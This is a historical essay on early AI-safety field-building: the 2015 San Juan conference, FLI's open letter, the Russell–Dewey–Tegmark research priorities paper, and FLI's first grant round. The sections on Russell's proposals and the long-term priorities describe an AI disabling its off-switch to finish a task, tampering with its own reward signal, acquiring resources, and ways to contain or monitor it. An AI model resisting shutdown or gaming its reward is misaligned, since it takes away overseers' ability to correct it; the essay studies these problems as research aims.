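Researchers who worked on human-level AI outside the normal publication channels accused the mainstream of having lost sight of its larger ambitions. Sutton called this an insult, "all the more so for being largely true". He thought the outsiders' weakness was that their ideas had received less rigorous vetting, and so had influenced the public more than science.

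### Russell's proposals

Russell gave the overview of the long-term future. Much of it repeated his argument about objectives, but Russell, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, also went through several ways of keeping a superintelligence safe and found a difficulty in each:

- People could seal the system off from the world. They could not do so completely, since a system that tells nobody anything is useless.
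- They could limit it to answering questions. Russell asked whether a superintelligent question-answerer could work without some agent inside it directing the computations, in which case the original problem would come back.
- They could ask a superintelligent verifier to check each new design before anyone switched it on. This helps only if checking an agent is easier than making decisions as good as the agent's own. If it isn't, the verifier is as hard to trust as the thing it checks.

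He put more hope in a cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring people's aims from their behaviour. His slides outline a game between a machine and a human. The goal is to find a reward function for the machine that makes the game's Nash equilibria turn out best for the human. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The machine would start with a wide range of guesses about what the human wants and would explore cautiously because it would be risk-averse.

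The earlier example of the town with ten units of land shows why a wide range of guesses helps. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to residents valuing parks as much as housing and to their not valuing parks at all. The plan with the highest expected value then gives parks half the weight of housing. If residents do value parks fully, that plan still gives them 95% of the best possible value, whereas a machine certain that parks were worthless would leave them no parks. Russell wanted a general result showing how the loss to humans depends on the error in the machine's estimate and on the machine's intelligence, but he did not have one to present.

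He also answered the charge that people with his concerns were Luddites. He said the goal was to let AI research continue by ensuring that its results were beneficial, and that this was "common sense" rather than a separate subject called the ethics of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports one of the few recorded audience reactions, loud laughter when he mentioned the idea that only Luddites who know little about AI worry about it. He ended with a slide saying that the AI community might be "running blindfolded" towards the biggest event in human history, and that the field might need to change how it defined itself.

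### A change of mood without a plan

Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, told the conference that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, though he gave no figure. He thought the main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that relied on something else to describe the surroundings, which no system could do. Even Stanley, the Stanford car that drove itself across a desert in 2005, was more or less blind. With working perception, researchers could use all those older methods in the real world. He added that researchers had not expected this because many of them had given up on neural networks.

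Tomaso Poggio of MIT, another participant, said in an interview in the autumn of 2014 that it would take another cycle of basic research, at least twenty years long, before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures. Poggio said the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

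Selman found no agreement about what to do. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had faced immediate dangers from particular experiments and could physically contain those experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict face recognition or the methods behind self-driving cars. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that monitor them as they run.

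Bostrom's talk, *The Road Ahead*, was mostly about building a field. He called for progress on the theory of control, more trust between AI developers and safety researchers, and "hirable safety experts" whom serious AI projects would want to employ. He also wanted the field to be orderly enough for people to tell good work from bad. This was a practical answer to the subject's lack of academic legitimacy. His list of what research would need within two years included the existing institutes and, with question marks, new groups at Berkeley and at MIT or Harvard.

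Some speakers simply described their research. Mitchell, in *Raising a Computer*, presented NELL, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010 and had collected 90 million candidate beliefs. He thought raising a computer this way over years, with some human guidance, was a good path to strong AI. One slide listed what NELL still lacked, including goals, a sense of time and a body. He did not mention danger in his slides, so his presence is evidence of little more than his willingness to discuss human-level AI in that company.

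### The poll and later accounts

FLI polled the AI researchers at the conference on when human-level AI would be more likely than not to exist. The median answer was 2045, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years or more. FLI does not give the number of replies or the exact question. The biographies list only about thirty AI researchers from universities and companies, so a few different answers could have moved the median by years. Still, the median is close to those of other surveys of the time, so the researchers in San Juan do not seem to have expected human-level AI unusually early. Bostrom showed a combined median of 2040 from four of those surveys, including the one MIRI had used in its reply to the Edge discussion.

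Tegmark gave the best-known account of the atmosphere. He told The New Yorker that the participants were "not people who are usually in the same room", and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. By the time Bostrom's session began, he said, people were ready to listen to each other. The order of the programme gave reason to hope for this, but Tegmark was the host and had every reason to remember the meeting going well. The Future of Humanity Institute, which sent much of its research staff, also had a stake in the outcome. It wrote of greater "attention and acceptance in the AI community", citing an open letter that came out of the meeting and Musk's decision to pay for research grants.

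An account from a sceptic would be more useful, but the secrecy rule makes one hard to find. Slides survive, but there is no record of the panel discussions. It is unclear whether anyone answered Sutton, what Yudkowsky and Legg said to each other in public, or whether Dietterich and Mitchell changed their views. The four speakers without published slides include Musk and Hassabis, who ran one of the leading AI laboratories.

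### OpenAI

Musk's silence is more interesting because he helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015. Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, was also in San Juan, and Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) names him as another co-founder. The two men could have talked there, but the list of attendees doesn't show whether they did or whether they discussed a new laboratory.

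Musk has given a different account of OpenAI's origin. He sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning its original purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI essentially came about because of a discussion with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time. According to evidence submitted before the trial, he and Altman formed their alliance in 2015, when they agreed to develop AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. The jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Altman, Brockman and Page do not appear in the conference's biographies or in the photograph.

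## January 2015: the open letter and its research agenda

The Future of Life Institute published its four-paragraph open letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the conference in San Juan ended. In an accompanying twelve-page document, Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute described the research they had in mind.

### What the letter asks for

Russell and colleagues begin the letter with a short history of AI research and its successes, such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. They explain that once a technique is worth money, even small improvements are profitable, which attracts more investment in research. They report a "broad consensus" that AI is progressing steadily and that its effects on society will probably grow. They recommend more research on making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and add that "our AI systems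 must do what we want them to do".

The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "risk", "danger" or "safety". Its only word for anything that might go wrong is "pitfalls". The signatories do not ask for a ban, a pause or regulation, and they do not say how much money should be spent or who should provide it. They also do not say who "we" are, although a weapon that does exactly what its owner wants can be a disaster for everyone else.

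Part of the letter's text comes from the op-ed that Tegmark had put together the previous April. Both contain the sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence, and both then mention the hope of ending disease and poverty, though the op-ed also included war. The op-ed then warned that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter turns to research that would reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

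### The headlines

Reporters had the letter by Monday, and many of them misrepresented it. BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but the signatories pledged nothing and did not propose to rein anything in. CNET's headline, preserved in a repost by the Center for Genetics and Society, was *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Live Science ran a story by Lewis titled *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*. The Irish site Silicon Republic illustrated its story, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (Gorey, 2015), with a picture of the Terminator. Gorey admitted that the letter was less dramatic than this suggested, but wrongly said it called for more regulation.

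The alarming material mostly came from older remarks by Hawking and Musk. The BBC story ends with Hawking's December warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race", and a reader who did not open the letter could easily have thought the warning came from it.

Some outlets covered the letter better. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) has a jokey headline about enslavement, but points out that the letter is much more upbeat than either man's warnings. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), on the news site Phys.org, has a headline that most signatories could have accepted. *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, in the trade magazine CIO, goes through the research document topic by topic.

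The angriest response came from another journalist. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accuses the BBC of a falsehood and many reporters of lying to their readers. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems. He said superintelligence was one thing people could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had written about little else.

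After Musk promised FLI $10 million for research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, Popular Science had to update its article. The writer conceded that he had underplayed FLI's interest in addressing superintelligence. He had been right about the letter's text but had misjudged the organisation behind it. As The Register had noted, FLI existed to reduce existential risks, so reporters who looked into the organisation had some reason to bring up extinction. FLI does not seem to have resented the coverage either. Galef's announcement for the institute, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), lists the BBC, CNET and Live Science under "sample media coverage".

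Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, argues that between 2014 and 2018 prestigious people from other fields shaped the public view of AI as an existential threat, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The letter is an odd case because many experts had signed it, but the headlines didn't mention them. As a result, AI researchers felt they had to reply to the headlines. In *Rise of the Machines*, Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, quoted two of the headlines and called the enslavement or destruction of humanity by machines "purely science fiction". He then listed what he saw as the real concerns, including trading algorithms that crash the economy. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had also mentioned automated trading.

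### Who signed

At the end of 2015 Russell and colleagues reprinted the letter in AAAI's *AI Magazine*, among the letters to the editor, with the names of about 110 early signatories. Russell is listed first, followed by Dietterich, the president of AAAI; Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel; and Rossi, the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. DeepMind's three founders are next. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in the revival of neural networks, appear soon after. LeCun also ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Norvig signed for Google, and Oren Etzioni signed as head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

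Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the European coordinating committee for AI, and Leslie Kaelbling, who founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, appear further down the list. The editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and *Communications of the ACM* also signed. Musk is listed 37th and Hawking 46th.

These names can't be in exactly the order in which people signed, though the magazine presents them that way. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice that the Cambridge centre posted on the day of publication, places Tegmark among the first seventy or so signatories, but he comes about hundredth in the printed list. Someone probably moved the best-known AI researchers to the top.

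At least five members of the 2009 panel are on the list: Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Mitchell and Etzioni. The panel had already recommended research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so they could sign without changing their minds. Sutton, who had told the conference that trying to control advanced AI was a mistake, is not among the printed names.

The number of signatures grew quickly at first. It was just over 70 on 11 January, more than 150 when The Register wrote about the letter the next day, and past 1,000 by the time of CIO's article. By about February it had passed 6,000, according to the University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015). Growth then slowed: *AI Magazine* reported nearly 7,000 at press time, and the counter on FLI's website later reached 11,251. FLI's much blunter *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025, which calls for a prohibition,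 has almost twelve times as many.

These totals are very weak evidence of opinion within AI, since anyone could sign online. The magazine's editor noted that the signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. Only the early names are useful evidence, and they support only a fairly weak conclusion.

Etzioni, for example, had published a reply to Musk and Hawking in December 2014, which the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes at length. He argued that they confused intelligence with autonomy, and that "both the fear mongering and the grandstanding are missing the point". A month later he signed the same letter they did. His criticism was compatible with signing. Twenty years earlier, he and Daniel Weld, another signatory, had written that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means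 of making them safe", and the letter asks for research into such means.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, signed early and gave his reasons in the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015). He thought that AI capable of threatening society was "likely still some way off" and that climate change needed attention sooner. He joked that AI researchers had spent the last 30 or 40 years predicting success in 30 or 40 years, and that he would say the same. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* complained that journalists routinely quoted LeCun and other researchers to counter alarm about AI.

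A small survey in the Georgia newsletter also shows how little anyone can infer about a person's fears from their support for a letter like this one. The university's AI institute emailed its students, staff and alumni and received a little over 70 replies. Only 32% thought AI would ever pose a significant threat to human existence, but 66% thought it worthwhile to fund research on its possible negative effects. Of the 11 current or former faculty members, 9 saw no existential threat and 7 supported the research, so at least 5 held both views. The institute called the survey unscientific, and the question about research covered all negative effects on society.

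The early signatures are better evidence that the subject had become more respectable. Five people from MIRI, including Yudkowsky, appear on the same list as the president of AAAI, and AAAI's magazine printed it. A year earlier, Russell had told GiveWell that colleagues avoided the subject because it was associated with a fringe. Now a university could advertise its signatories, as the University of Washington did in *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). The mild wording probably made this possible. A text about extinction would have lost Etzioni, and very likely LeCun and Walsh. Hinton and Bengio signed such a text in 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but much else had changed by then.

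### The research priorities

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the first draft of the attached document with help from two FLI researchers, and took comments from Horvitz, Dietterich, Hassabis and many others. They revised it for *AI Magazine*, which published it alongside the letter. More than half of the document covers short-term problems, many of them outside computer science.

In economics, Russell and colleagues want to know which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and how this will affect wages and inequality. They point out that unemployment is not the same as leisure, and suggest studying what makes groups flourish when they don't need to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar. They also suspect that gross domestic product may become a poor measure of how well a heavily automated economy serves people.

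The legal and ethical questions are just as practical. They include how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive property damage, whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such weapons might start a war by accident. An economist or a lawyer could work on any of these without having an opinion about superintelligence.

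For computer scientists, the paper divides the ways a system can fail into four areas. Verification is about whether a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity is about whether those requirements were the right ones ("Did I build the right system?"), since a system can meet them and still do harm. Security is about preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. Control is about what people can do once a system is running and turns out to be wrong.

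The same four headings return in the long-term half of the paper:

| Area | Short-term work | Long-term work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Proving that software meets its requirements | Systems that rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Choosing the right requirements | Learning what people value |
| Security | Keeping attackers out | Containing a system that may itself cause harm |
| Control | Handing a car back to its driver | Systems that would resist being switched off |

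Much of the paper's persuasiveness comes from this arrangement. A reader who accepts that a self-driving car needs verification has already accepted the vocabulary for discussing a superintelligence, and each long-term problem looks like a harder version of something engineers already work on. The comparison is mostly fair, but it is weaker in the last row because a car does not try to stop its driver from taking the wheel, as a superintelligence might.

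### What a proof can and cannot guarantee

Engineers could already prove a good deal about ordinary software. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal description of what it should do. This check gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Russell and colleagues suggest building AI systems on such software and verifying the AI itself one component at a time.

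AI systems are harder to verify than ordinary programs for two reasons. First, a robot's designer only partly understands the surroundings it will act in, whereas a programmer knows how the machine running an ordinary program works. It may be practical to prove only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. Second, AI systems learn, so their designer does not know in advance exactly what program will be running.

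Learning theory offers guarantees of a weaker kind: with high probability, the system's error rate will be low. Russell and colleagues object that these usually require unrealistic conditions and prohibitive amounts of data. A textbook formula, which they do not give, shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a learner chooses among *N* possible rules and finds one that makes no mistakes on its training examples. To be sure, with probability 1 − δ, that the rule's error rate is at most ε, it is enough to have

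*m* = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 32 million different forms. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula then asks for about 22 billion examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, but the formula can't guarantee that they will. It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training examples, which is no help to a car that learned to drive in Arizona and meets its first snow.

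Even a perfect proof guarantees a system's behavior only if the proof's assumptions about the environment hold. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." In the air traffic proof that Russell described to Quanta Magazine, φ is that every aircraft's acceleration stays within certain limits, and ψ is that no two aircraft collide.

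A system with such a proof can still do harm in two ways. First, φ may be false. If an aircraft breaks up in the air, for example, its acceleration may go outside the limits, and the theorem no longer guarantees ψ. Second, ψ may hold and people may still dislike the result.

The robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook fails in this second way. Its ψ is that it cleans up as much dirt as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor has 100 grams of dirt on it and the robot has time to dump and re-collect that dirt ten times a day. It collects 100 grams if it cleans the floor once and stops, but 1,100 if it keeps dumping. Proving that this robot satisfies ψ therefore proves that it will keep dumping dirt on the floor, and better verification would only make this bad behaviour more certain. The paper's remedy is to redefine ψ in terms of how clean the floor is.

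The two problems can also combine, so that satisfying ψ is harmful only because φ is false. For example, a robot may be required to keep the floor clean (ψ) and assume that every small object on the floor is rubbish (φ). If somebody drops a wedding ring, the robot will satisfy ψ by throwing the ring away.

Engineers cannot avoid this problem by verifying ψ itself, because proving that a requirement leads to beneficial behaviour would take a formal definition of "beneficial", which they do not have. Russell and colleagues add that this difficulty is familiar in software, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Even complete success at verification would therefore leave Russell's main worry, a machine with the wrong objective, unresolved.

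### The long-term priorities

The long-term half begins with systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. If such systems modify themselves, a proof about the original may not cover its successors. Here the paper discusses a problem that MIRI had been working on. Suppose a program will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version will behave well. The new version will act on whatever it can prove, so the old one must first establish that those proofs can be trusted. If both use the same formal system, the old version must prove that its own reasoning can be trusted. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The old version could establish trust in a successor that uses a weaker system, but after enough generations the successors could prove very little.

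Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle to a certain kind of guarantee. A program could still improve itself by trial and error, as engineers improve most things, but without that guarantee.

In its discussion of validity, the paper explains why designers can't just write down human values. Nobody can turn even a body of law into a utility function. A literal version would be unsatisfactory anyway, because legislators expect people with ordinary background values to apply the law flexibly. Using rewards raises the problem of wire-heading again, in which a machine tampers with its own reward signal. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.

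The paper's main suggestion is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998 and developed algorithms for with Andrew Ng in 2000. The difficulty is deciding what to assume about the person the machine is watching. In the version of 23 January 2015, Russell and colleagues describe this person as a reinforcement learner. In the later magazine version, they changed this to someone "rational or nearly rational". People often act less rationally than that, and a machine that assumed otherwise might mistake their errors for preferences. The paper also mentions other models of human thinking as alternatives.

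It also asks how a machine's learned concepts will hold up in radically new situations, and notes that little work existed on this. The question has remained more relevant than the hope of verifying an AI one module at a time, because the leading systems of the following decade were large neural networks that do not divide cleanly into modules.

The security proposals include "containers" for systems that might misbehave. Russell had told the conference that nobody could seal a useful system off completely. The paper's outlook is slightly more optimistic, and it suggests designing an AI and its container together so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

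The paper comes closest to Bostrom in its discussion of control, which covers machines that protect themselves in order to finish a task. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of finishing if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is then 72%. Disabling the switch would raise that back to 90%, so the machine has a reason to do so even if it has no fear of death.

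Russell and colleagues used MIRI's term "corrigible" for a system that does not resist being switched off, repurposed or altered. They thought research on such systems looked feasible, perhaps through a better choice of utility function. The obvious choice is to reward the machine for being switched off, but if the reward is too small, the machine will still protect itself, and if it is too large, the machine will look for ways to get somebody to press the switch.

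Acquiring resources is a similar problem. One idea in the paper is to make the machine discount the future heavily. If it counts each day's results at half the value of the day before, results ten days away are worth about a thousandth as much as today's, and the machine will rarely gain by spending those ten days gathering resources. But it would also give just as little weight to damage that appears in ten days' time. The paper also proposes goals of limited scope and experiments on simple systems.

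Russell and colleagues discuss superintelligence and the intelligence explosion only at the end, mostly in other people's words. They quote the 2009 panel, including its "overall skepticism", and then Horvitz's plans for the Stanford study, which mention systems that could "threaten humanity". Horvitz was a former AAAI president, which made him useful to quote to readers who distrusted Oxford philosophers.

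Russell and colleagues chose their references with the same care. The short-term half cites mainly computer science, law and economics. The long-term half cites papers from established journals and conferences alongside Bostrom's book and six technical reports that MIRI had issued itself in 2014. On resources, for instance, it cites work on the drives of advanced AI together with a 1995 article in *Artificial Intelligence* on how an agent's actions can gradually make its environment suit it better. The connections to mainstream research are real but uneven. Inverse reinforcement learning had a mainstream literature in 2015, while corrigibility had hardly any literature outside MIRI.

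### The insurance argument

Researchers disagreed widely about whether human-level AI would arrive at all, so Russell and colleagues had to justify starting on the long-term problems. They argue that few people would say with great confidence that the probability is negligible. To show that confident experts can be badly wrong, they repeat the story of Rutherford and add Richard Woolley, the British Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Probes have since visited every planet in the solar system, though no person has. They conclude that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

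The comparison with home insurance works up to a point. If a house is worth $300,000 and has a one in a thousand chance of burning down each year, the expected annual loss is $300. Many owners would still sensibly pay $500 for insurance, because losing the house would ruin them. They buy the policy without expecting a fire, and the Georgia faculty members who saw no existential threat but supported research were reasoning in much the same way.

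But insurance pays out after a fire, and nobody could collect after losing control of a superintelligence. The value of the research therefore depends on how much it reduces the probability of disaster, which the paper does not try to estimate. Someone who expected human-level AI in a century or more could reasonably object that research from 2015 would be useless by then.

Another weakness of the insurance argument is that it doesn't indicate how to divide money among different dangers. If each of seven billion lives is valued at a million dollars, the $10 million of research that Musk promised to fund would pay for itself by lowering the probability of extinction by about 1.4 in a billion. Hardly anyone could rule out a reduction that small, whether the money went to AI or to any of dozens of other imagined disasters. The argument therefore also applies to the rival dangers that Walsh had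 listed, which included biotechnology and resource depletion.

The paper mentions in passing a better argument than this one, that much of the proposed work would be useful even if human-level AI never arrived. Software with fewer bugs and household robots that understand what their owners want would still be worth having. Fire insurance, by contrast, pays nothing to a homeowner who never has a fire. The argument from everyday usefulness supports work on value learning and verification well, but it gives much less support to research on Gödel's theorem and self-modifying machines.

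The insurance argument also doesn't support spending more than a modest amount. Selman seems to have had very little spending in mind, since he told Popular Science that runaway self-improvement was a job for "a few people", who would first have to define the problem.

Some critics thought that precautions against AI risk might have greater downsides than they seemed to. Etzioni had warned in December that unjustified fears could lead people to constrain AI and lose advances that might save lives. In the magazine version of the paper, though not in the January version, Russell and colleagues report that unnamed people had called their agenda and concerns "anti-AI". They "vigorously contest" the description and reply that AI will affect society more as it becomes more capable, so AI researchers have a duty to make sure that the effects are good.

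This is convincing as a statement of their intentions, because nothing in the letter or the paper would restrict AI research. But it does not address Etzioni's worry about what frightened people might do. The BBC had already told its readers that the experts wanted to rein in AI research.

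## 2015: grants for university research

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published the open letter, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for a research programme that the institute would run. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). He added that he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

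This was a loose paraphrase of a letter that never uses the word "safety". The signatures probably showed Musk that there were respectable researchers to fund, rather than convincing him of the danger. He had spoken about the danger in public the year before, was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre (CSER, 2015), and had given a talk in San Juan less than two weeks earlier.

### The call for proposals

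The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued its call for proposals the same month, and *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reproduces the full text. The call includes the op-ed's warning, which the letter omitted, that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. Applicants who read the call knew that FLI was worried about this, though signatories of the letter might not have.

FLI would not fund work on making AI more capable. It gave priority to research on keeping AI beneficial even if it became far more capable, but it also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be important first steps. Researchers with no interest in superintelligence could therefore apply. The computer science topics were the four areas from the research priorities paper.

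FLI also wanted projects that the usual funders, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the defence research agency DARPA, would probably turn down as too speculative or too long-term. These criteria were hard to meet, since proposals still had to be rigorous enough for expert reviewers.

Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV. Reviewers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the best of these, and the finalists had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to fifteen pages. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a panel met in late June to rank them. FLI announced the results on 1 July, after what Tegmark called a "grueling expert review" in *And the winners are…* (2015). Nearly 300 applicants had asked for $105 million, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). About one in eight got a grant, and the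 programme paid out about a fifteenth of the money requested.

FLI put the total at about $7 million for 37 projects. Musk's share was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

Open Philanthropy's money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's donation had to go out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel gave $100,000 of the first year's money to a one-year project, only $1.9 million a year would be left for three-year projects, and $100,000 would go unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread short projects over a longer period.

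### Who got the money

The awards that FLI listed in its annual report add up to $6.70 million, a little less than the announced total. Sorting them by the recipient's main affiliation gives this:

| Recipients | Grants | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI and computer science researchers at universities and laboratories | 22 | $3.53 million | 53% |
| Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI | 5 | $2.15 million | 32% |
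| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer school | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |
| Others, mostly in law, policy, economics and psychology | 8 | $0.83 million | 12% |

A few people could be placed in a different row, but moving them would not change the overall result much. Russell received $342,727, the largest grant for a single project. Rossi received $275,000, and Dietterich and Veloso, a past president of AAAI, received $200,000 each. Together these four received about $1.02 million. Most of the grants went to mainstream researchers, but by far the largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom, who had been worried about AI all along. It funded a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), the grant would make his institute the largest in the world working on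 smarter-than-human AI.

Russell's project was to develop the cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning he had outlined in San Juan. One difficulty was that people's abilities are limited. A machine that took behaviour as a direct guide to preferences might conclude from humanity's failure to cure cancer that people do not much mind the disease. The machine's time is also limited, so it has to decide how long to think before acting. Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute received $227,212 for work on a closely related problem, how to infer what people want when they act on impulse or procrastinate, as when someone keeps putting off a tax return despite not wanting to pay the fine.

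Dietterich described his project as a third stage in the history of AI. Early programs worked on "known knowns", such as chess, where the program has complete information about its world. From the 1980s, researchers used probability to handle "known unknowns". He wanted to deal with "unknown unknowns", things that the designer had not anticipated. For example, a car's vision system that has learned to tell pedestrians from cyclists may confidently label a horse as one or the other. Dietterich's team planned algorithms that would detect that the horse is unlike anything in the training data, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Such a system would rule out unsafe actions before maximising utility. It would also monitor as many variables as possible to detect unanticipated side effects. This monitoring partly answers Russell's argument about the variables left out of an objective,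 but the system would still have to determine whether anyone cares about the changes it detects.

Veloso's robots already ran errands around buildings at Carnegie Mellon. She proposed to make them explain their choices when asked, by analyzing the records of what they had sensed and done. AAAI's 2009 panel, which included her, had called for this kind of research.

MIRI's $250,000 was for the most abstract work. Its researchers compared themselves to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could launch a rocket into space. They planned simple mathematical models of corrigible agents and of agents that reason about themselves. A separate $36,750 project at Cambridge would implement partial solutions to the obstacle that Gödel's theorem poses for self-modifying programs. But the panel also gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory,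 who in his summary dismissed the proof-based approach as "not proving much at all" because its assumptions about the world are unrealistic. He preferred machines that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supports.

Many of the other projects had little to do with superintelligence. They included studies of trading algorithms that might destabilise markets, of human control over autonomous weapons, and of tax policy in an automated economy. The Fortune story *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) focused on these practical questions, such as who should get the ticket if a robot runs a red light. Daniel Dewey, who ran the programme for FLI, told the magazine that most AI research resembled the work of a power-plant engineer who makes the reactor more efficient, whereas the grants were for work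 like that of an engineer who makes sure it doesn't blow up.

### What Open Philanthropy thought went wrong

Open Philanthropy published one review of its grant soon after the awards and another in April 2017. Both are favourable overall, as one would expect from a funder, and FLI's staff read them before publication, so the criticisms are probably mild, though fairly specific.

In its first review, Open Philanthropy blamed several problems on a tight schedule and too little advice from people who had run grant competitions in AI. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible. Others did not know whether to negotiate with their universities over the 15% limit on overheads, which is far below what American research universities normally charge. FLI had also led Open Philanthropy's staff to expect better first-round proposals than they found when they read them.

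The pressure to keep budgets small probably did more damage. The call had described project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but FLI later advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 project grants were below that. In its second review, Open Philanthropy put the average grant at around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Professors had to write fifteen pages to apply, and their chance of getting a grant was small.

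Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy never asked them why, but it suspected that the small budgets had contributed, and that they might also help to explain why deep learning was under-represented. Only two of the published summaries centre on deep learning, and those projects received about $142,000 between them, 2% of the total. In retrospect this looks like the programme's most serious gap, because people went on to use deep learning to build the systems that the funders were worried about. Technology companies were already competing for deep learning researchers in 2015, so a grant too small to cover a student can't have been very tempting.

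### Results and the second round

By the end of 2016, a year and a half after the awards, the grantees had produced more than 40 academic publications, and the grants had paid for 15 workshops and five courses, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2016 Annual Report* (2017). Open Philanthropy repeated a figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers. FLI's online list has 43 entries, but they include several working papers and technical reports, one of them from 2013, so the number of peer-reviewed papers was somewhat lower. According to FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), the grantees produced another 33 papers in 2017, which would bring the total above 70.

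The meetings may have mattered as much as the papers. In June 2016 Dietterich and two MIRI researchers helped organise a workshop on reliable machine learning at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. That summer MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks in Berkeley, which Russell, Dietterich, Selman and Rossi attended. Russell also taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" at Berkeley with two colleagues.

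Open Philanthropy was cautious about how much of this to credit to the grants, and even more cautious about its own contribution. It estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its money. Of these, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Dewey, who had since joined its staff, was partly judging his own work. He thought that four of the 37 were particularly likely to help the field grow and that nine others were promising enough for Open Philanthropy to have considered funding them itself.

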